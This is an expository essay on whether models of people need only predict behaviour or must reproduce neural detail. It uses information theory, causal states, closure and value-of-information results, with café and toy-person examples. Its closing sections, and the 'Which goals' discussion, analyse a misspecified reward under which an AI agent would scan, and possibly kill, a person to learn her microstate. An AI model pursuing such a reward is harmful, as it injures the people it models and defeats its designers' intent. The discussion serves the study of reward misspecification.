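# Predictive Sufficiency versus Mechanistic Completeness in Modeling Humans

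## Two standards for a model of a person

A model of a person is anything that can be used in the person's place to answer questions about them. Examples include a barista's memory of a regular customer, an economist's equation and a neural network trained on purchase records. Psychologists, economists, neuroscientists and builders of artificial intelligence (AI) all make such models, and they judge them by two different standards. The first is whether the model gets the person's behaviour right, and the second is whether it reproduces the physical processes that cause that behaviour.

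The simplest way to predict whether a particular café customer will choose coffee or tea is to log her past orders. If the log shows after some months that she orders coffee on most days and tea in hot weather, a system can forecast accordingly without any description of how she decides. A far more ambitious system, which nobody can yet build, would start from the state of all the synapses in her brain (the junctions through which nerve cells signal to one another), add the chemistry and activity of the cells, and compute what happens up to the moment she orders.

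The log consists of behavioural traces, which are records a person leaves by acting, such as choices, texts, interviews and survey answers. The ambitious design requires the neural microstate, which is the detailed physical state of a brain at one moment, including its cells, connections, chemistry and activity.

A model of a person has *predictive sufficiency* for a task if it predicts the person's behaviour as precisely as the task requires. The task determines what the model must predict, how much error is tolerable (ε) and the range of conditions in which the forecasts must hold (C). The model is sufficient if its average error over C is no greater than ε. Changing any of these requirements can change whether the model is sufficient. A log that correctly predicts a customer's order four days in five is accurate enough for ordering milk, but probably not for a machine that starts brewing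 before she reaches the counter. It doesn't help predict what she will order after her doctor forbids caffeine, because that case is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the conditions under which the model's data were collected.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made this relativity part of his definition of a model. Under his 1965 definition, quoted in *Philosophy of Modeling* (Podnieks, 2018), one object is a model of another to the extent that an observer can use it to answer the questions that interest the observer. Minsky thought the definition would be circular or ambiguous without the observer. An earlier example, given by the psychologist Kenneth Craik in 1943, is Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine that looked nothing like the sea but used pulleys and levers to add up oscillations of different frequencies and give the height of the tide.

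A model of a person is *mechanistically complete* if it captures the full physical state and causal workings that produce the person's behaviour, down to the neural microstate. This definition doesn't refer to any task. A complete model, if anyone could run it, would presumably also be sufficient for almost any task, so the two standards are compatible. The dispute is over whether any task requires completeness.

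### Between the order log and the synapse

The two standards lie at the ends of a scale, and most scientific models of people fall between them. Researchers usually describe this range using three levels that the vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises. The computational level specifies what problem a system solves and why. The algorithmic level specifies the procedure it uses and the representations the procedure operates on. The implementational level specifies the physical hardware, such as neurons, that carries out the procedure.

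For the café customer, the problem might be to get the most enjoyable drink for the money. The procedure might be to keep a running estimate of how good each drink is, adjust it after every cup, and order the drink with the higher estimate. The implementation is whatever her neurons do to carry this out. The running estimate is a cognitive mechanism, a process at the level of memory, learning or valuation. A description of it contains more than the order log and far less than the microstate. If the café switches to worse beans, a model of the running estimate, unlike the log, predicts a drift towards tea before the first tea order appears.

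Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. Pillow (2024) reads Marr's three-level scheme as implying that the computational level is superior to the other two. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) argue for keeping all three levels because each gives a different perspective, and understanding an information-processing mechanism requires all of them. But their claim is about understanding, and a café can have the right cup ready for a customer without understanding the mechanism behind the customer's choice.

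A model's predictive success is also little guide to where it lies on the scale. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, criticising a language model trained on psychology experiments that its makers offer as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Many different internal organisations can produce the same outputs from the same inputs, so a close match in behaviour does not establish a shared mechanism, just as an aeroplane flies without working like a bird. The argument is sound, but it also implies that a model can forecast well even if it is a bad theory of the mind.

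A case from embryology suggests that a model can predict the effect of an intervention without including every underlying mechanism. *Models in biology* (Gunawardena, 2014) describes how Julian Lewis modelled the clock that times the formation of somites, the paired blocks of tissue that an embryo lays down one after another along its length. His model was a simple loop in which a protein shuts off its own gene after a delay. For the mouse, a protein half-life of 20 minutes gave steady oscillations with a period of just over 120 minutes, close to the real one. With a half-life of 30 minutes, the model's oscillations died away after three or four peaks. Ryoichiro Kageyama's laboratory then engineered mice whose protein had a 30-minute half-life, and their embryos formed three or four clear somites, after which the pattern blurred.

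The model left out the randomness of gene expression and the signalling between cells, though both occur in the tissue. Gunawardena admits that he doesn't know how such simplicity emerges from the molecules, and he calls the case a personal favourite, so it is hardly representative. But it does show that a coarse model can still predict correctly after an intervention if it includes the right few causes. The same may not be true of models of human choice.

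### The noise ceiling

People answer the same question inconsistently, which limits how well a model can predict their answers. The noise ceiling is the best prediction score attainable on a dataset given this inconsistency.

Suppose the café has 200 days of orders from the customer, 160 for coffee and 40 for tea, with no pattern that the system can detect. The best it can do is forecast coffee every day, which will be right 80% of the time. A system that imitated her inconsistency, forecasting coffee on a random 80% of days and tea on the rest, would be right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Her order on one day also matches her order on another 68% of the time, so a model can predict a person better than the person's own earlier answer does.

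A raw accuracy score means little without the ceiling for comparison. A model that is right about this customer 78% of the time has almost no room to improve. If a model scores 95%, either the answers leaked into its data or it used information that the ceiling didn't account for.

The second possibility matters because a ceiling holds only for a given description of the question. Suppose the system's input also includes the temperature. Fifty of the 200 days were hot, and on those she ordered coffee 20 times and tea 30 times; on the other 150 days she ordered coffee 140 times. Forecasting tea on hot days and coffee otherwise gives 30 + 140 = 170 correct answers, or 85%, because part of what looked like noise was due to the weather.

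This is the best opening for an advocate of completeness. The variation left unexplained after adding the thermometer may be noise only to a system that has no data from her brain. Measuring her neural microstate a moment before she speaks might raise the ceiling on accuracy again, perhaps by a lot, but nobody has the measurement that would settle how much. Since no forecast can be right more than 100% of the time, all of neuroscience could add at most 15 percentage points in this example to the accuracy that a notebook and a thermometer already provide.

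### Where a complete description would stop

In a 1945 paper on the role of models in science, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the mathematician Norbert Wiener joked that "the best material model of a cat is another, or preferably the same, cat". By a material model they meant a physical stand-in, as opposed to a formal one made of symbols. A model is useful because it is simpler than its target. If every improvement makes it more like the target, the end result is the target itself, not a model of it.

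The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the corresponding point about people in 1979, in a passage that Da Pelo and colleagues quote. He argued that if a model of the mind is unrestricted, any program with the right outputs will do, whatever general-purpose computer it runs on, whereas applying every possible restriction results in a whole human being. Da Pelo and colleagues describe the pursuit of ever more structural likeness as a regress towards the microscopic physical world. They propose choosing a level of description and enforcing the constraints at that level.

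The idea of mechanistic completeness does not specify how detailed a model must be. Synapses contain receptors, receptors are proteins, and proteins change their behaviour as the cell attaches and removes phosphate groups. Gunawardena notes that even biologists who prize detail never include all of it, and asks whether anybody really wants every phosphorylation site in the model. It is also not obvious how much of the body to include, since what the customer orders depends on her blood sugar and her gut as well as her brain. The brain also changes over time, so a microstate recorded on Monday no longer describes it on Tuesday. *Advancing One Health Toxicology Through the Common Carp (Cyprinus carpio) Model* adds to the cat remark that, because organisms keep changing, the model would have to be the same cat over the same stretch of time.

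A defender of mechanistic completeness can answer that a complete model may leave out details below some scale, because they average out and make no difference to what the person does. This may well be true of brains, but it is a claim about what matters for behaviour, to some degree of precision and over some range of conditions. The defender is therefore using predictive sufficiency to decide how much detail a complete model needs. The definition used here stipulates that a complete model goes down to the neural microstate, which makes completeness a definite target but doesn't show that this level is a natural place to stop.

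Rosenblueth and Wiener, quoted by Podnieks, concluded that science has only partial models to work with because the human mind is finite. A large computer could hold far more detail than a human mind, which weakens their reason somewhat but doesn't remove it, since computers are also finite and somebody still has to decide which details to include.

### Prediction and explanation

Scientists often want the mechanism for its own sake, and that is a respectable reason to look past behaviour. The statistician Galit Shmueli separated the two aims in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010). When a model forecasts a quantity and the penalty is the squared error, its expected error on a new case splits into three parts:

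expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the variability that no model with the same inputs can remove; the noise ceiling expresses the same limit in another unit. Bias is the gap between the model's average forecast and the true average, and variance is how much the forecasts would change if the modeller fitted the model to a different sample. A researcher who wants to explain behaviour tries above all to reduce bias, because the aim is an accurate account of the causes. A forecaster minimises the total error, and so accepts some bias if doing so reduces variance by more. A model known to be wrong can therefore predict better than the true one when data are scarce or noisy.

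Adding detail to a model makes the variance problem worse. Gunawardena's rule of thumb is that fitting a detailed biological model to data determines about 20% of its parameters and leaves the other 80% poorly constrained. A model of the customer's brain with a parameter for every synapse, fitted to 200 drink orders, would be an extreme case, because the orders could never determine the synapses. Finding the microstate therefore requires measuring the brain, since it can't be inferred from behavioural traces, however many are collected.

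A model can also make excellent forecasts without representing the causes of what it predicts. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites experiments in which models learned to predict the paths of planets accurately, but probing showed that they had not internalised Newton's mechanics. The paper also uses an old example from philosophy. Given the angle of the sun, one can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow as easily as the shadow's length from the height. Only the height explains the shadow, but the shadow is enough for someone who just needs to know how tall the pole is.

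An agent that acts in the world usually needs to know things like what a customer will order, and perhaps what she would order if the price went up. Predicting her response to a higher price requires some knowledge of causes, and Posner and colleagues are right that purely predictive models tend to fail when conditions change. But her sensitivity to price is a cause at the level of how she values things, so the agent doesn't need a model of her synapses to make this prediction.

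### Which goals would ask for completeness

For most goals, then, a model of a person is a means to an end, and its detail is worth having only as far as it improves the agent's actions. An agent that sought the full microstate would need a different kind of goal, and three claims about such a goal are easy to confuse.

A complete description of a person is a coherent goal once somebody fixes the lowest level to be described, for instance every synapse and its chemistry at noon on Tuesday. Reaching that goal may take enormous resources, but it is clear what would satisfy it. Without a lowest level, a critic might call the goal *incoherent*, meaning that no outcome would count as reaching it. "Describe this person completely, at every level" comes close to that, because there is always a further level to describe.

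A different complaint is that the goal is coherent but misspecified, meaning that it rewards something other than what its designers wanted. Suppose the café's owners only want to predict the customer's drink orders, and they reward their system for every bit of uncertainty it removes about her because they expect this to improve the forecasts. It does at first, but once the forecasts are as accurate as they can get, the system still earns reward for learning facts about her brain, and a brain scan earns more than another year of orders. The proposal for a maximally curious AI might have a similar problem, depending on what the AI is curious about.

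Finally, the goal may be both coherent and intended. Researchers working on brain emulation, for example, aim to build a computer model that reproduces a brain's parts and their interactions, and thereby its behaviour.

Two questions need separate answers: what goal would reward a system for mechanistic completeness, and whether anyone would set that goal on purpose. Arguments on this subject tend to go wrong when they infer one answer from the other. A goal that no sensible person would want can still be coherent, and a machine can still pursue it. Proving that some well-defined reward would favor synaptic detail is no evidence that anyone would knowingly choose that reward. The consequences of a mistake are also uneven, because collecting a customer's drink orders doesn't harm her, whereas completely describing her brain may require destroying it.

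## What a model must keep in order to predict behaviour

An agent that only needs to forecast what a person does can discard every detail that doesn't affect its forecasts. Mathematicians have worked out exactly which details these are for idealised processes. A perfect predictor of such a process can be surprisingly small, but the mathematics can't show whether a brain scan would improve forecasts of a real person.

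### Summaries that lose nothing

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a quantity X takes each value x with probability P(x), its entropy is

H[X] = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

This is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions that a well-organised questioner needs to find out the value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, because heads is usually a safe guess. If H[Y|X] is the average uncertainty that remains about Y after someone learns X, then

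I[X;Y] = H[Y] − H[Y|X]

is the average information gain about Y from observing X.

A summary T of data X is a *sufficient statistic* for predicting Y if I[T;Y] = I[X;Y]. A forecaster can then predict Y as well from T alone as from all of X. No summary can do better, because compressing or rearranging X never adds information about Y.

The café's log records 200 of the customer's orders and the temperature on each day. Suppose she has one fixed chance of choosing coffee on hot days and another on cool days, and her past orders don't otherwise affect later ones. Then the counts of coffees and teas on hot days and on cool days are sufficient, and the café could discard the log and forecast just as well. But if she avoids having the same drink three days in a row, the sequence matters and these four counts are no longer sufficient. So whether a summary is sufficient depends on how the data arise,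 which the forecaster usually has to assume.

The full log is also a sufficient statistic, but it keeps more information than prediction requires. A sufficient statistic is *minimal* if it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic. The four counts can be computed from the full log, but the log is not minimal because it cannot be reconstructed from the counts.

### Causal states

For behaviour that unfolds over time, the data are the past and the thing to predict is the future. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, identified the minimal sufficient statistic for this case. They sort all possible pasts into groups, and put two pasts s and s′ in the same group exactly when they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow:

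s ~ s′ if and only if P(future = f | past = s) = P(future = f | past = s′) for every future f

Each such group is a *causal state*. A second customer always orders coffee the day after a tea, and is equally likely to order either drink the day after a coffee. Her history, however long, belongs to one of two causal states: pasts that end in coffee and pasts that end in tea.

In the long run she orders coffee two days in three, so a forecaster who ignores her past has 0.92 bits of uncertainty about her next order. Knowing her causal state cuts this to an average of 0.67 bits, with one bit after a coffee and none after a tea. Nothing else in the log reduces it. The causal state has an entropy of 0.92 bits, so the forecaster has to store 0.92 bits about the past to gain 0.25 bits about the future. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the amount stored is never less than the amount gained.

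Their proof that no smaller summary predicts as well starts from the fact that no summary of the past can predict better than the whole past. Causal states predict as well as the whole past, because every past in a state gives the same forecast as the state does. Any other grouping that predicts equally well cannot mix pasts from two causal states, because the mixed group's forecast would be a blend of two different forecasts, and a blend is more uncertain than the forecasts in it are on average. For the second customer, merging the two states would give a one-in-three chance of tea every day and raise the uncertainty back to 0.92 bits.

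Each of the rival's groups must therefore lie inside a single causal state, so anyone who knows the group also knows the causal state. A quantity can't have more entropy than one that determines it, so the rival takes at least as many bits to store as the causal states. For instance, grouping the customer's pasts by her last two orders gives three equally common groups, which take 1.58 bits and predict no better. Shalizi and Crutchfield also prove that any rival that matches the causal states in both accuracy and size is the same grouping under other labels, except perhaps for pasts with zero probability.

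All this applies to predicting futures of every length, which is the hardest version of the task. Two pasts that lead to the same predictions for next week but different ones for next year belong to different causal states, though a café that only needs to predict tomorrow's order can merge them. Predictive sufficiency is usually easier still to achieve, because it tolerates some error. A forecaster working from a given record therefore never needs to keep more than the causal states, and for many tasks can keep less.

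Shalizi and Crutchfield assume that the forecaster knows the exact probability of every sequence and uses only the process's own past. They also assume that the process moves in discrete steps through discrete values, has no spatial extent, and keeps the same statistics forever. Hardly any of these assumptions hold for real people. When a customer gives up caffeine, the statistics of her orders change, and a café that checks the thermometer is using information from outside her order history. A forecaster also can't get exact probabilities from two hundred orders, and so can only approximate the causal states.

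The word "causal" is a little misleading here. Shalizi and Crutchfield use it in what they call the weakest sense that mathematics allows, in which one kind of event regularly leads to another. A causal state of the customer's orders needn't correspond to anything particular in her head.

### How the task decides which details count

The same grouping works for physical states. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, apply it to thermodynamics, where a few quantities such as temperature and pressure stand in for the positions and speeds of all the molecules. They start from the variables that an observer can measure and cares about, then divide the possible microstates more finely until the system's present class predicts its future as well as its whole history could. They call the coarsest classes that achieve this the system's macrostates. These depend partly on the observer, who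 picks the variables, and partly on the dynamics, which determine how finely the microstates must be divided. If the observer picks no variables, every microstate falls into one class, and the forecast that the system will stay in that class is always right but useless.

Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, makes the task part of the definition. Fix a quantity to observe, the number of steps to look ahead, and the circumstances that the system will meet on the way. Each microstate ω then produces a definite series of observations, Ψ(ω), and two microstates are equivalent for the task if they produce the same series:

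ω ~ ω′ if and only if Ψ(ω) = Ψ(ω′)

The resulting classes keep exactly the distinctions the task needs. Merging any two would make some forecast wrong, and there is no need to split one because its members all lead to the same forecasts. The classes may change with circumstances. Brain states that differ only in how much the customer would enjoy decaffeinated coffee may be equivalent while she drinks what she likes, but not after her doctor forbids caffeine.

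An advocate of mechanistic completeness might reply that if nobody can tell in advance which details will matter, it is prudent to record them all. Palessandro even constructs a system in which no algorithm can decide, for every candidate variable, whether it will ever become relevant. The system runs arbitrary computations, and a variable becomes relevant only if a corresponding computation halts, which no general method can determine.

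However, the construction needs infinitely many microstates. In a finite deterministic system, a long enough search would settle every such question, though Palessandro concedes that the search may be hopeless in practice. The ordinary worry still applies to finite systems, because a model fitted under one set of conditions can omit something that matters under the next. That is a good reason to keep somewhat more detail than the current task requires, or to collect more data when conditions change, but it would take a further argument to show that a model must include every synapse.

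### When neural detail adds nothing

Suppose an agent could record the customer's neural microstate as well as her orders. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) provides a framework for asking precisely whether the extra record would improve the agent's forecasts. They start from a computer adding two numbers, where the result depends on the numbers and not on the spin of the electrons in the transistors. They then ask when a natural system has a level of description that is similarly independent of its physical details.

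They take a fine-grained process X, here the successive microstates, and a coarse process Z that X determines, here the orders. They define two machines for predicting the future of Z. The coarse machine uses only the past of Z, and its states are the causal states of Z. The fine machine uses the past of X. It groups together the microscopic pasts that give the same probabilities for the future of Z, so it keeps only the neural detail that helps predict the orders. The fine machine predicts at least as well as the coarse one, because the past of X determines the past of Z.

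*Informational closure* holds when the fine machine isn't any better either:

I[past of X; future of Z] = I[past of Z; future of Z]

for futures of every length. *Causal closure* looks like a stronger requirement. It holds when the states of the two machines correspond one to one, so that her record of orders already reflects every microscopic distinction that matters to her later orders.

Rosas and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent. If the states correspond, the machines make the same forecasts. For the converse, suppose that the coarse machine forecasts as well as the fine one. The fine machine's states are the coarsest grouping of microscopic pasts that predicts Z fully, so any other grouping that predicts Z fully must determine them. The coarse machine's states are one such grouping, so they determine the fine machine's states. They are also the coarsest grouping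 of Z's own pasts that predicts Z fully, so they can't contain a distinction that the fine machine's states lack, and each set of states therefore determines the other.

The proof assumes discrete time, discrete values, stationary statistics and infinitely long pasts, and it requires Z to be an exact function of X and its history. Rosas and colleagues caution that closure is "causal", in the sense of guaranteeing what would happen under an intervention, only if X describes the system completely. If X leaves something out, as every existing brain recording does, closure is only a claim about prediction.

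The theorem doesn't establish that any particular process is closed, so whether human behaviour is closed over neural detail remains an empirical question. One of their small examples, adapted to the café, shows what the answer depends on. Suppose the customer's brain is always in one of three conditions, and tomorrow's condition depends only on today's. In conditions a and b she orders coffee, and in c she orders tea. If the chance of moving to c is the same from a as from b, knowing which of the two she is in doesn't help predict her orders, so they are closed. If the chance is 5% from a and 35% from b, a scan that distinguishes them may improve the forecast, unless her past orders already show which condition she is in.

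Closure fails completely in another of their examples. A process moves among four microstates, of which 1 and 2 look like A from outside, and 3 and 4 look like B. From 1 or 3 it always moves to a state that looks like A, and from 2 or 4 to one that looks like B, with even odds between the two candidates each time. The sequence of letters is then equivalent to a series of fair coin tosses, so past letters don't help predict the next one, even though the current microstate determines it. A person who worked like this would be an ideal case for the advocate of completeness, since the noise ceiling on forecasts from her behaviour would be 50% and a brain scan would raise it to 100%.

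The Hopfield network, a simple model of memory, is an example of the opposite. Its neurons switch between two values and tend to settle into one of several stored patterns. Because the connection strengths are built from these patterns, the input to each neuron depends only on how closely the network's current activity overlaps with each pattern. In a network that stores five patterns, five overlap scores therefore predict the next five scores as well as a complete list of the neurons' values could. This is closure over neural detail, but the scores describe a cognitive mechanism (memory retrieval) rather than behaviour alone, and computing them requires knowing the stored patterns. The connections in real brains may not be built from stored patterns in this way.

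Nobody can run the full test on a human, because nobody has a complete neural microstate. Rosas and colleagues say that estimating their machines for large systems is difficult even when the data exist. Researchers have only been able to test partial brain recordings, which provide some evidence about closure but do not settle whether it holds.

Closure also differs from predictive sufficiency. If a customer chose her drink each morning by tossing a perfectly random coin, her orders would be closed, since no earlier scan could reveal the toss. But no forecast of them would be accurate enough for a machine that brews drinks in advance. Behaviour that isn't closed can still be predictable enough for the task.

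### A toy person

In a simplified example, a person's microstate consists of ten independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 and fixed over time. Every day she chooses between option 0 and option 1. Each choice matches bit 1 with probability 0.9, and given bit 1, her choices on different days are independent. The other nine bits never affect her choices, so for predicting them, her 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible microstates form just two classes of 512.

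Let h(p) be the entropy of an event that happens with probability p:

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A forecaster who knows nothing about her has h(0.5) = 1 bit of uncertainty about her next choice. After reading bit 1, the forecaster expects the choice to match it with probability 0.9. The remaining uncertainty is h(0.9) = 0.469 bits, so the information gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, and reading the other nine bits as well does not increase it.

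Suppose instead that the forecaster has no scanner and has seen one past choice. The next choice will match it if both agree with bit 1 or if neither does, which has probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The remaining uncertainty is h(0.82) = 0.680 bits, and the gain is 0.320 bits.

With three past choices, there are two cases. All three are the same with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.730. Bit 1 then has that same value with probability 0.729/0.730 = 0.9986, and the next choice does too with probability

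0.9 × 0.9986 + 0.1 × 0.0014 = 0.8989

This leaves h(0.8989) = 0.472 bits of uncertainty, a gain of 0.528 bits. In the remaining 27% of cases the choices split two to one. Two opposite choices cancel, so the forecaster is no better off than with a single choice and gains 0.320 bits. The average gain is

0.730 × 0.528 + 0.270 × 0.320 ≈ 0.47 bits

| What the forecaster knows | Bits gained about the next choice | Shortfall against reading bit 1 |
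|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.53 |
| One past choice | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Three past choices | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Bit 1 | 0.53 | 0 |
| All ten bits | 0.53 | 0 |

Watching her for three days therefore gives almost nine-tenths of the information that a perfect brain reading would. The forecaster only has to remember how many more 1s than 0s there were among the three choices. Each 1 multiplies the odds that bit 1 is a 1 by nine, and each 0 divides them by nine, so this difference is a sufficient statistic.

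As the record grows, the forecaster approaches certainty about bit 1 and the shortfall approaches zero. Given the infinite pasts that Rosas and colleagues assume, her choices are informationally closed. After any finite number of choices, a scan would still add information, though soon very little. The value of the last 0.06 bits depends on how the agent uses the forecast.

The toy person is easy to predict from her record because bit 1 never changes. If bit 1 were set at random every morning before she chose, her past choices would not help predict the next one, but a scan that morning would still give 0.53 bits. Real people presumably have both lasting tastes, which leave many traces in their behaviour, and passing states that end before leaving any. The case for measuring brains to predict behaviour rests mostly on the passing states, which must be measured before the choice is made.

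### What behaviour cannot reveal

An agent could learn nothing about the toy person's other nine bits from her choices, even if it observed infinitely many. Shalizi and Crutchfield similarly observe that, for processes in general, a theorist can elaborate the internal states at will and still generate the same observed behaviour. A theorem from 1956 shows that idle details are not the only ones that can stay hidden in this way.

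The computer scientist Edward F. Moore studied machines in sealed boxes, which an experimenter can investigate only by giving inputs and watching outputs. *Inexhaustible uncertainty*, a text from the University of Auckland, restates his result that there is a machine in which every pair of states can be distinguished by some experiment, yet no experiment can determine which state the machine started in.

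This is possible because testing the machine changes it. Suppose it has two buttons and may have started in state 1, 2 or 3. Pressing the left button distinguishes 1 from 2, but sends 1 and 3 to the same state with the same output. Pressing the right button distinguishes 1 from 3, but sends 1 and 2 to the same state with the same output. Whichever button the experimenter presses first, no later test can tell two of the possible starting states apart.

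An experimenter with two identical copies of the machine could press a different button on each, but people don't come in identical copies. Asking a customer whether she would pay more for coffee may change her answer to the next question, and nobody can return her to her earlier state to ask the questions in the other order. Moore proved only that such machines exist, not that brains are among them. His theorem does show that a detail can affect behaviour even when it is impossible to infer that detail from the behaviour.

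Moore's experimenter knows how the machine works and lacks only its starting state, whereas psychologists also have to discover how the mind works. In the 1970s they disagreed about what the mind holds when someone pictures, say, a chessboard. Some thought it holds something like a picture, and others thought it holds a set of abstract propositions about which piece stands where. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavioural experiments couldn't decide between them.

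His reason was that a representation does nothing until some process operates on it. An experiment therefore tests the two together, and if the prediction seems wrong, a theorist can keep the representation and change the process. Anderson used this approach to defend a deliberately crude picture theory, in which images are grids of coloured dots. Critics had objected that people can call up an image directly from a phrase such as "my living room", without searching through a stack of pictures. Anderson answered this objection by linking the pictures to verbal labels, which worked as an index.

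More generally, he argued that wide classes of representations can yield identical behavioural predictions, and that the propositional theory and the theory of pictures plus words can reproduce each other's predictions. For example, people take longer to judge whether two shapes match the further one has been turned. This can be explained by a mental picture that rotates gradually or by a propositional list of coordinates that the mind updates a few degrees at a time, and the predicted delays can be the same.

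Hayes-Roth criticised the argument in *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978), a paper for the RAND Corporation. Pylyshyn published another critique in 1979, and Anderson responded to both. One objection is that a system that imitates another by translating back and forth at every step does extra work, which ought to take time or memory. Anderson had partly allowed for this, since he accepted that parsimony and efficiency might rule out some theories, perhaps enough to show whether the mind uses one code for words and pictures or two. Mimicry also covers only the behaviour that the theorist set out to match, so two theories that predict the same behaviour in healthy adults may predict different effects from a drug or an injury.

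This indeterminacy is mostly harmless to an agent that only wants forecasts. Models that mimic each other over the conditions it cares about give the same forecasts there, so it can use whichever takes the least compute to run. An agent that wanted mechanistic completeness would have to find out which model was right. For that it would need "decisive physiological data", the one exception Anderson made to his conclusion.

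## Which goals pay for more detail

Decision theorists use the *value of information* to measure how much a further detail about a person would help an agent. It is the expected improvement in a decision's outcome from learning something before deciding. A complete description of a person's brain has a high value for some goals, but for most it is worth little more than a log of the person's orders.

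### What a fact is worth

Suppose an agent must choose an action a without knowing the state of the world θ, and let u(a, θ) measure how good the outcome is. If it chooses at once, the most it can expect is

V(no data) = maxₐ E[u(a, θ)]

where E is an average weighted by how probable the agent thinks each state is. If it observes X first, it can pick a different action for each result x:

V(X) = E over x of { maxₐ E[u(a, θ) | X = x] }

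The value of information, V(X) − V(no data), is never negative. The agent can always take the action it would have taken without the data, and the value of that action averaged over all results is V(no data). Switching to a better action after some results can only raise this average. The value of information is zero when the same action is best for every result.

The thermometer raised the café's accuracy from 80% to 85% by changing which drink it starts on hot days, so the reading adds an average of 0.05 correct drinks a day. Suppose the café has a humidity gauge instead. Two-thirds of days are dry, and the customer orders coffee on 90% of dry days and 60% of the rest. The gauge reduces uncertainty about her order by 0.09 bits, but coffee is the best guess on both kinds of day, so the reading adds no correct drinks.

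The same reading becomes more valuable if the café can also wait for her to order. If a late drink is worth 0.7 of a prompt one, waiting is better than guessing on humid days, and the expected payoff rises from 0.8 to ⅔ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 0.7 ≈ 0.83.

The number of bits in a piece of information is a poor guide to its value. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 1966 remark by Ronald Howard, who helped found decision analysis. If losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, learning of either event gives the same amount of information.

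The proof that information never hurts assumes an ideal Bayesian agent that updates its probabilities correctly and computes without using time or resources. It also assumes that observing is free and has no side effects. But brain scans are expensive, and a customer who learns that the café wants to scan her may go elsewhere.

### For every missing detail, some goal rewards it

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem that settles whether mechanistic completeness could be useful for a given goal. Suppose X and Y are two sources of information about the same unknown state θ. Y is a *garbling* of X if someone who has X, but doesn't know θ, could use X to produce an imitation that is statistically identical to Y whatever θ is, perhaps by adding random noise. For example, a smudged photocopy of the order log is a garbling of the log. Blackwell's theorem says that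 Y is a garbling of X if and only if X is at least as useful as Y in every decision problem.

One direction is easy to see. If Y is a garbling of X, an agent with X can simulate Y and act on the result, so it can always do at least as well as an agent with Y.

Conversely, if Y is not a garbling of X, Y is worth strictly more than X in at least one decision problem. Each method of imitating Y from X can be described by its probability of giving each result y in each state θ. These descriptions form a convex set, because choosing at random between two methods is also a method. The description of the real Y lies outside this set, so some plane separates the two. If the plane's coefficients are used as the payoffs for announcing y in state θ, the real Y gives a higher expected payoff than any imitation.

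Let θ be a person's neural microstate, X her behavioural traces, and Y the traces together with a brain scan. An agent with Y can always ignore the scan, so Y is never less useful than X. If the scan contains any detail that nobody could reproduce from the traces, an agent with Y can do better in some decision problem. The simplest such problem is to guess the detail. The toy person had ten independent bits, and only bit 1 affected her choices. An agent that earns 1 for naming bit 7 correctly will be right half the time without a scan, however many choices it has watched, and every time with one. If it must name all ten bits, watching unlimited choices raises its chance of success from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 512, while a scan makes success certain.

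Goals that reward a complete description are therefore coherent once someone specifies the lowest level of detail. However, "some decision problem" includes any possible payoff rule, even a bet on whether a brain has an odd number of synapses.

Blackwell's ranking also leaves many pairs of sources unranked. A scanner that could read only bits 2 to 10 would reveal nine bits of the toy person's microstate, while three of her choices reveal less than one bit. Neither source is a garbling of the other, and an agent that wants to predict her next choice should use the three choices.

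### The same person under two rewards

Suppose one agent earns 1 each time it offers the toy person the option she is about to choose, and another earns 1 for each bit it learns about her microstate. The first does best to offer whatever she has chosen more often. After three choices, the majority matches bit 1 with probability 0.972, and her next choice matches bit 1 with probability 0.9, so the offer is right with probability

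0.972 × 0.9 + 0.028 × 0.1 = 0.88

| What the agent has observed | Chance of a correct offer | Bits learned about the microstate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0 |
| One choice | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Two choices | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Three choices | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Unlimited choices | 0.90 | 1 |
| A full scan | 0.90 | 10 |

The second choice adds 0.21 bits but doesn't improve the offer. If it matches the first, the agent offers the same drink as before, and if it differs, the two drinks are equally good guesses. The second choice helps only once there is a third to break the tie.

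After three choices, a scan would raise the chance of a correct offer by about 0.02. That advantage soon fades because the agent keeps learning from her orders. A free and harmless scan on the third day is worth about 0.065 correct drinks over all her future visits. If the scan kills her, the agent loses all its later earnings, which would have been about 8.9 over the next ten visits.

The agent rewarded for each bit it learns about her can get at most one bit from her choices, however long it watches, while a scan gives it all ten. Its reward doesn't depend on her being alive. Only this agent has a reason to use the scanner, even if both agents have one and hold the same beliefs about her.

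The second reward would be misspecified for a café owner who only wanted better service. A neuroscientist mapping brains might intend it, but she would presumably also require that her subjects survive.

The case for scanning is stronger when conditions change. Suppose that while the toy person takes a certain medicine, her choices match bit 2 instead of bit 1, again with probability 0.9, and that the agent has only seen her without the medicine. On the first day of treatment, its offer is right 50% of the time, compared with 90% if it scanned her. But after three days of watching her on the medicine, its offer is right 88% of the time without a scan. Over the whole treatment, not scanning loses the agent about 0.6 drinks compared with scanning.

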